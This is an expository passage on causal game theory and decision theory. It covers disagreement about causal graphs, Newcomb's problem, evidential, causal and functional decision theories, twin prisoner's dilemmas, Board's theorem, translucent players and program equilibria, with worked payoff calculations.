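Suppose the workers in the job market think the firm expects them to choose by tossing a coin. They also think the firm estimates the share at 1/2, so they expect it to hire everyone, and nobody studies. The real firm anticipates this and rejects all non-graduates. If the workers instead think the firm expects only hard workers to study, they expect it to hire only graduates. Everybody then studies, the real firm rejects all the graduates, and the average worker gets −3/2. The prediction depends on the policy assumed at the bottom level, which no agent in the model has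 chosen. Foxabbott and colleagues' solution can guarantee only that agents above that level respond rationally, although they say it guarantees common knowledge of rationality.

Deep hierarchies can also become large. If each of two agents considers three models possible at every level, a hierarchy four levels deep can contain $3+9+27+81=120$ models for each agent.

### Disagreement about the causal graph

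Agents may also disagree about which arrows exist. Suppose fixed software does the hiring, and the records show that hard workers study, lazy workers don't, and the software hires exactly the graduates. The records perfectly fit both a graph in which the software reads applicants' education and one in which it reads a test of temperament.

Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium*, start with a single decision maker who is unsure which causal model is true. They use Leonard Savage's theorem on rational preferences to argue that such a person should choose the action $a$ that maximises

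$$\sum_g P_C(g)\sum_c P_g(c\mid do(a))\,u(c),$$

where $P_C(g)$ is the person's probability for causal model $g$, and $u(c)$ is the utility of consequence $c$.

Let $x$ be a worker's probability that the software reads education. A hard worker gets 4 by studying under either graph and expects $5(1-x)$ without a degree, so studying is better if $x$ exceeds 1/5. A lazy worker expects $5x-2$ from studying and gets 0 otherwise, so studying is better if $x$ exceeds 2/5. Workers with the same temperament and payoffs can therefore make different choices because they disagree about whether the graph has an arrow from education to the software's decision.

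Experience may not settle the disagreement. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who intervenes in each period, observes part of the effect and updates her beliefs about the causal model. But a hard worker who goes to university gets a job under either graph, so she would learn which graph is right only by skipping university.

In a causal Nash equilibrium, each player maximises this kind of expected utility, given the other players' actions. (Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues' formula for games omits the sum over causal models, but their theorem for one decision maker includes it.) An equilibrium exists if each player's set of actions is nonempty, compact and convex, and preferences are continuous and quasi-concave. A choice between two separate actions doesn't meet the convexity condition unless players can randomise. Hammond and colleagues regard this model as essentially a Bayesian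 game in which an unknown causal model determines the outcomes.

Vonk and colleagues adapt the idea to influence diagrams in their causal Bayesian game. The agents agree on a list of possible graphs, but each has private beliefs about which is correct and about the other agents' beliefs. No graph may contain a directed path from one agent's decision to another's, so the model excludes the ordinary job-market game, where the firm sees the worker's choice. In their example, a defender is unsure whether an attacker can observe the defender's ability to retaliate.

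As printed, Vonk and colleagues' equilibrium condition chooses a separate strategy for each graph and multiplies the agent's expected utility by a belief about that graph. Multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change which strategy is best, so the beliefs have no effect. A modeller should instead add up these weighted utilities over all the graphs that the agent can't tell apart, as in the formula for a single decision maker. The modeller also has to ask each agent for probabilities for the graphs and for the other agents' beliefs. Vonk and colleagues think existing elicitation methods can supply these, but warn that computing equilibria may be too complex in practice.

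### Telling disagreement from irrationality

When a firm turns away profitable applicants, it is better to check whether some plausible belief would make this a best response before concluding that the firm is irrational or loosening its rationality relation until the behaviour fits. When nobody studies, any estimate of the share of hard workers below 1/3 explains why the firm rejects everyone. If the firm knows that hard workers are more likely to study, no estimate of the share explains why it would hire non-graduates and reject graduates. A mistaken belief about who studies would explain it, but an analyst who allows enough mistaken beliefs can explain almost any behaviour.

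We cannot separate beliefs from preferences using records of choices alone. The firm that believes the share is 1/4 makes the same choices as the firm in the converted game, which believes the share is 1/2 but gives lazy workers three times as much weight relative to hard ones. Gal and Pfeffer make a similar criticism of Bayesian games, where different utility functions may reflect different beliefs or preferences.

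Experiments can help. If nobody studies, a firm that believes the share is $p$ and loses $L$ by hiring a lazy worker should hire when

$$L<\frac{4p}{1-p}.$$

The limit is 4 if $p=1/2$ and 4/3 if $p=1/4$. The table shows how three firms that all reject non-graduates at $L=2$ would respond to two changes.

| Why the firm rejects non-graduates | $L$ falls to 1 | Firm sees proof that half of workers are hard-working |
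|---|---|---|
| It believes the share is 1/4 | Hires | Hires |
| It gives lazy workers three times the relative weight | Hires | Rejects |
| It follows a fixed rule | Rejects | Rejects |

The second test works only if the firm trusts the evidence. A pessimistic firm that thinks the count is wrong will look like a firm with unusual preferences.

Agents' forecasts are another kind of evidence. If nobody studies and the firm rejects everyone, the workers may have shared the firm's pessimism and expected rejection, or they may have expected to be hired. Their choices are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to ask them what they expected. If the common prior matches the true frequencies, as in the example with two kinds of district, forecasts will be right on average. Forecasts that are wrong in the same direction across many districts are therefore evidence against that model.

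With enough repeated choices, an analyst can also estimate which model of the game an agent is using. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) describes a simple form of this inference, in which an observer solves a decision maker's influence diagram and then uses the decision maker's actions as evidence about variables the observer can't see. Gal and Pfeffer built a network to play rock-paper-scissors, with blocks for opponents who follow a predicted pattern, opponents who expect others to exploit that pattern, and opponents who reason one step further. The program updated its probabilities for these blocks as it played, and beat each of the top ten programs from an earlier competition in 3,000-round matches. But Gal and Pfeffer had disabled a feature that made the competition winner return to equilibrium play when it was losing. If an opponent plays each move with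 probability 1/3, its moves give no evidence of what it believes about the other player.

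## Modelling agents whose policies are predicted or copied

In an ordinary causal game, an agent's policy affects events only through the agent's actions and through the policies that other agents choose in response. It has no effect on the probability tables of chance variables. This assumption fails when something in the situation responds to the policy itself, such as when a psychologist interviews someone and predicts what they will do, two copies of a program play against each other, or one program reads another's source code.

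If a modeller draws the psychologist's prediction as a chance variable, the causal game needs a probability table for it that is right under every policy. No such table exists, because people with different policies get different predictions. The modeller can fix this by adding an arrow from the person's decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction. This is a new kind of arrow, because in the mechanised games described earlier, arrows between mechanism variables point only to decision rules.

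### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box contains either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. A person can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if they expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

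Let $D$ be the person's act, $\tilde D$ their decision rule and $U$ the money they get. If the opaque box is full with probability $x$, intervening on the act gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(D=\text{one box})]=1{,}000{,}000x,$$
$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(D=\text{both})]=1{,}000{,}000x+1{,}000.$$

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 whatever $x$ is. But if we intervene on the policy, and the graph has an arrow from policy to prediction, $x$ changes too:

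$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(\tilde D=\text{one box})]=0.99\times1{,}000{,}000=990{,}000,$$
$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(\tilde D=\text{both})]=0.99\times1{,}000+0.01\times1{,}001{,}000=11{,}000.$$

The one-box policy is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about both policies, which a good overall record doesn't guarantee. If 99% of people take one box, a predictor that always predicts one box is right 99% of the time, and everyone finds the million, including those who take both boxes.

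The modeller also has to say how the predictor treats people who randomise. Suppose the predictor forecasts whichever act is more likely, again with 99% accuracy. Someone who takes one box with probability just over 1/2 then expects about 990,500, which is more than either deterministic policy gives.

One could instead model the predictor as an agent rewarded for correct predictions. An ordinary mechanised game then already has an arrow from the person's policy to the predictor's. However, its only Nash equilibrium is for the person to take both boxes and the predictor to predict this, because a best response holds the other agent's policy fixed. If the person could publicly commit to taking only one box (a pre-policy intervention), the predictor would respond by filling that box. So the arrow affects the person's choice only if the person considers the predictor's response when comparing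 policies.

### Decision theories as calculations on a graph

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses this graph to distinguish theories of rational choice. Unlike influence diagrams, its models assign probabilities to decisions. Levi and Spohn reject such probabilities for an agent deliberating about its own decision.

Causal decision theorists intervene on the act. This cuts the arrow from the decision rule to the act, so the act gives no information about the prediction, and they take both boxes. Evidential decision theorists condition on the act instead. Taking one box is evidence that the person has a one-box policy, and therefore that the predictor filled that box. The expected payoffs are again 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, so they take one. In functional decision theory, which Eliezer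 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, the agent intervenes on the decision rule and also takes one box.

Evidential and functional theorists disagree when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor fills the second box if they expect the person to take only that box after seeing that it is full. The person now has four deterministic decision rules to choose from.

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Expected money |
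|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | 990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | 990,010 |
| Take both | Take both | 11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | 10,010 |

Once an evidential theorist sees the million, their own choice gives them no further evidence about the prediction, so they take both boxes, as a causal theorist does. But a predictor who expects this will usually leave the box empty. Both theorists would therefore gladly commit in advance to taking only the box with the million, which a functional theorist does without any prior commitment.

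MacDermott and colleagues call a decision theory updateless if it chooses a whole decision rule without conditioning on the agent's observations $O$. In their classification, evidential, causal and functional theories can each be updateless or not, which gives six theories.

| Theory | Calculation | Newcomb | Both boxes transparent | Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $\mathbb{E}[U\mid D,O]$ | One box | Both | Cooperate |
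| Causal | $\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(D),O]$ | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful functional | $\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(D),O]$, logical model | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | $\mathbb{E}[U\mid \tilde D]$ | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | $\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(\tilde D)]$ | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | $\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(\tilde D)]$, logical model | One box | One box | Cooperate |

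("One box" in the transparent case means on seeing the million. One sentence in the paper has causal theorists taking one box there, but the paper's formula and its own table give both.)

The arrow to the prediction has to start from the person's decision rule rather than their act. If the predictor forecast the act, the person could decide to take one box exactly when the second box was empty, and every prediction would be wrong. The graph would also contain a cycle, because the act would affect the prediction, which would affect the act through what the person sees in the second box. A prediction of what the person would do on seeing a full box depends only on their rule, so it avoids both problems.

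### A dilemma with a twin

The last column of the table is about a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with the same source code. The payoffs in this section come from Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

An evidential theorist expects the twin to make the same choice they do, so cooperating brings 2 and defecting brings 1. If the twin makes the same choice only with probability $m$, the expected payoff is $2m$ for cooperating and $m+3(1-m)=3-2m$ for defecting. The evidential theorist therefore cooperates if $m$ is above 3/4.

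For theorists who intervene on the policy, whether to cooperate with a twin depends on what the intervention changes. Updateless causal theorists change only the compiled program that one twin is running. The other twin's program stays the same, and the graph shows the shared source code as a common cause of two separate policies. These theorists defect. Functional theorists change how the source code compiles wherever it runs. Their graph has an arrow from one twin's policy to the other's, and they cooperate.

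MacDermott and colleagues call the second kind of model logical-causal. Their graphs show what follows from each version but do not establish which one an agent should use.

### Board's theorem

Game theorists have mostly discussed the same disagreement by asking what a player believes the others would do if that player chose differently, without drawing policies as variables.

In Aumann's 1987 framework, each possible state of the world specifies what every player chooses and believes. A player is rational if no other strategy has a higher expected payoff, given the player's actual beliefs about the others' choices. The economist Oliver Board added a function $f$ in 2006, where $f(\omega,s)$ is the state closest to $\omega$ in which the player chooses $s$. With $p(\omega)$ for the player's probability of state $\omega$, and $\sigma_{-i}(\omega)$ for the other players' choices there, the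 expected payoff of switching to $s$ is

$$\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,u_i\big(s,\sigma_{-i}(f(\omega,s))\big).$$

A player is causally rational if no switch would bring more than the actual choice. Aumann's definition has $\omega$ in place of $f(\omega,s)$, so the two definitions agree if

$$\sigma_{-i}(f(\omega,s))=\sigma_{-i}(\omega)$$

for every strategy $s$ and every state the player thinks possible. In words, the player believes that switching would not change what anyone else does. Board proved that this independence condition is necessary as well as sufficient for the two notions to coincide. (It must be necessary only if the equivalence is to hold for all payoffs, because when payoffs are constant every choice is rational on both definitions.)

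Without the condition, it can be causally rational to cooperate. Bonanno gives an example with four states, described here from player 1's side.

| State | Player 1 | Player 2 | State that player 1 believes in | Closest state where player 1 defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | Cooperates | Cooperates | $\beta$ | $\delta$ |
| $\beta$ | Cooperates | Cooperates | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ |
| $\gamma$ | Defects | Defects | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ |
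| $\delta$ | Defects | Cooperates | $\delta$ | $\delta$ |

Suppose the true state is $\alpha$, but player 1 thinks it is $\beta$. They expect a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they cooperate. In fact, player 2 would have cooperated either way, so defecting would have brought player 1 a payoff of 3. Player 1 is still rational in this sense, because rationality here depends only on what a player believes about the effects of their choice.

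Some philosophers hold that no rational player could have such beliefs. William Harper and Robert Stalnaker argue that the players in a simultaneous game choose independently, so one player's choice cannot affect the other's. But Wolfgang Spohn argues that the two choices may have a common cause even though neither affects the other. Bonanno adds that game theorists already let a third player think that two others will act alike, as in Aumann's example of business-school graduates.

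A common cause justifies expecting the twin to match, but it doesn't show that the twin would have defected if the player had defected. Intervening on one act leaves the common cause unchanged. So Spohn's argument supports evidential decision theory better than it supports the claim that Board's condition is violated.

Bonanno (2021), in *Rational play in games*, suggests avoiding these counterfactuals by modelling what players believe before they choose, when every action is still open. "If I cooperate, my twin will cooperate" then means only that the player rules out the outcome in which they cooperate and the twin defects. This describes the twins' reasoning well, but it does not settle whether their belief is justified.

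### Players who may give themselves away

A player's intentions may show. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, imagine two firms deciding whether to sue each other. Suing gains $r$, and being sued costs a larger amount $p$. Each firm discusses its plan with its board, and believes that a plan to sue will leak with probability $\varepsilon$, in which case the other firm will sue too. If it otherwise expects the other firm not to sue, suing changes its expected payoff by

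$$r-\varepsilon p,$$

so it does better not to sue if $\varepsilon p$ exceeds $r$. When suing gains 1 and being sued costs 100, a leak probability above 1% is enough. In Bonanno's dilemma, defecting gains 1 and the other player's defection costs 2, so the probability of detection has to exceed 1/2.

In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) allow for doubt about the other player. Suppose a player intends to cooperate and believes that the other player will cooperate with probability $\beta$. The first player also believes that, if they switch to defection, the other will notice with probability $\alpha$ and then defect too. Cooperating is worth $2\beta$ and defecting is worth $1+2(1-\alpha)\beta$, so cooperating is better if $2\alpha\beta$ exceeds 1. If $\beta$ is 0.8, for example, $\alpha$ must be above 0.625.

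The theory is meant to explain why people cooperate even in anonymous experiments. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the experiments, and cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. The result requires only that players believe they may give themselves away.

Cooperation is harder to get from a real leak. Suppose firm 1 decides first, its decision may leak, and firm 2 then makes a final decision. Firm 2 does better by suing no matter what it has heard, so firm 1 gains nothing by not suing. For the leak to deter firm 1, firm 2 must also have a reason not to sue, such as a fear that its own plan will leak. Halpern and Pass considered modelling the leaks as moves in a larger game, but the firms could keep reacting to each other's reactions without limit. They instead described only what each player believes would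 happen after a switch.

If we put no limits on these beliefs, rationality rules out very little. Halpern and Pass prove that it rules out a strategy at first only if some alternative's worst payoff is better than the strategy's best. The analyst deletes such strategies and repeats the test on those that remain. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating can bring 2 and defecting can bring as little as 1, so both survive. If the players also know each other's strategies, they may both cooperate or both defect. It isn't possible for only one to cooperate, because that player would get 0 and could guarantee at least 1 by defecting.

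### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium in 2004 as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because two programs that always defect are best responses to each other, but there are others.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits a different program against it faces defection and gets at most 1. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. The program is fragile because two versions that differ by a single space will defect against each other.

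Other programs can cooperate without being identical. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. If the maximum length is large enough, two copies of this program both find a proof and cooperate, even though each needs a proof about the other before it can cooperate. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, which says roughly that if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then one can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate, and their code guarantees that it is true if it has a short enough proof.

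A program can also simulate its opponent, though two simulators could simulate each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying the simulated action. Two such programs always stop and cooperate. Against a program that always defects, one of them cooperates with probability $\varepsilon$, so the defector gets $1+2\varepsilon$ on average, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2.

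Programs can enforce threats that translucent players would not believe. Suppose two players each announce 1, 2 or 3. Both get the lower number, and a player who announced the higher one gets an extra 0.5. Two programs can sustain an announcement of 2 by both players if each announces 2 against a copy of itself and 1 against any other program, because a player who switches to another program then gets at most 1.5. But a translucent player who announces 1 gets only 1, while any other number guarantees at least 1.5. So if everyone would still be rational after a player switched announcements, nobody announces 1. Once both players rule out 1, announcing 2 brings at most 2 and announcing 3 brings at least 2.5, so both announce 3.

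People make conditional commitments too. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives legal contracts and shops' promises to match competitors' prices as examples.

Full access to a program's code is an extreme case. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only a probability distribution over the programs their opponent might have submitted. If that distribution is the same whatever the opponent submits, the game is equivalent to the original one. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and also led to more cooperation when successful programs became more common over time.

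### Whether the added arrow is causal

To test whether the added arrow is causal, we can ask what would happen if somebody changed the policy.

| Change | Does the other side respond? |
|---|---|
| A person's policy before the predictor examines them | Yes, the prediction can change |
| A person's policy after the prediction | No |
| The policy of one twin | No |
| The source code before both twins compile it | Yes, both policies can change |
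| The program that a player submits | Yes, the other program reads the new code |

In Newcomb's problem, the arrow from policy to prediction represents a causal effect if the policy variable is the person's disposition when the predictor examined them. One could check this by randomly assigning people policies before the examination and recording the predictions. But the person chooses after the examination, and the single policy variable in the original graph doesn't distinguish these two times. A causal theorist can replace it with two variables, and draw arrows from yesterday's disposition to the prediction and to today's decision rule. Changing today's rule then does not affect the prediction, so taking both boxes is again better by 1,000.

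A causal theorist can consistently take both boxes and still wish they had committed to one box before the prediction. On the figures above, they would have paid up to 979,000 to make that commitment. A policy-based theorist replies that someone who reasons this way in front of the boxes was probably already disposed to do so when the predictor examined them, and so will usually find the opaque box empty. Similarly, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that drawing the act as an isolated node may be convenient but may not identify the best action. The policy-based theorist is right that people disposed to take one box end up richer, though taking one box still means forgoing 1,000 once the prediction is made, as the causal theorist says.

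For the twins, the added arrow is a modelling choice, because no experiment that changes one twin's compiled program would reveal an effect on the other. A functional theorist asks instead what would happen if the code they share gave a different result. The answer is clear for exact copies but much less clear for an opponent running an older version of the code. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to learn the effects of logical interventions from experiments.

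Evidential theorists avoid this problem because they need only records of how similar agents fared, but those records must come from agents who acted for reasons like the decision maker's own. In the causal prisoner's dilemma, for example, the payoffs of people who stayed silent on instinct were a poor guide to the payoff from staying silent on instruction. MacDermott and colleagues think the updateless version of evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, since the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined.

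A modeller can represent a program game without a new kind of arrow by drawing each player's choice of program as an ordinary decision. Each program's action is then a chance variable with arrows from both decisions. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that if one player had submitted a different program, the other player would not necessarily have done the same. The players therefore satisfy Board's independence condition when they choose programs, even though each program's action depends on the other program.

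The same approach works for Newcomb's problem if the person actually chooses a policy before the prediction. The modeller can draw that choice as a decision with an arrow to the prediction, and causal and evidential theorists will both choose one box. They disagree only about cases where the person never had that earlier choice.
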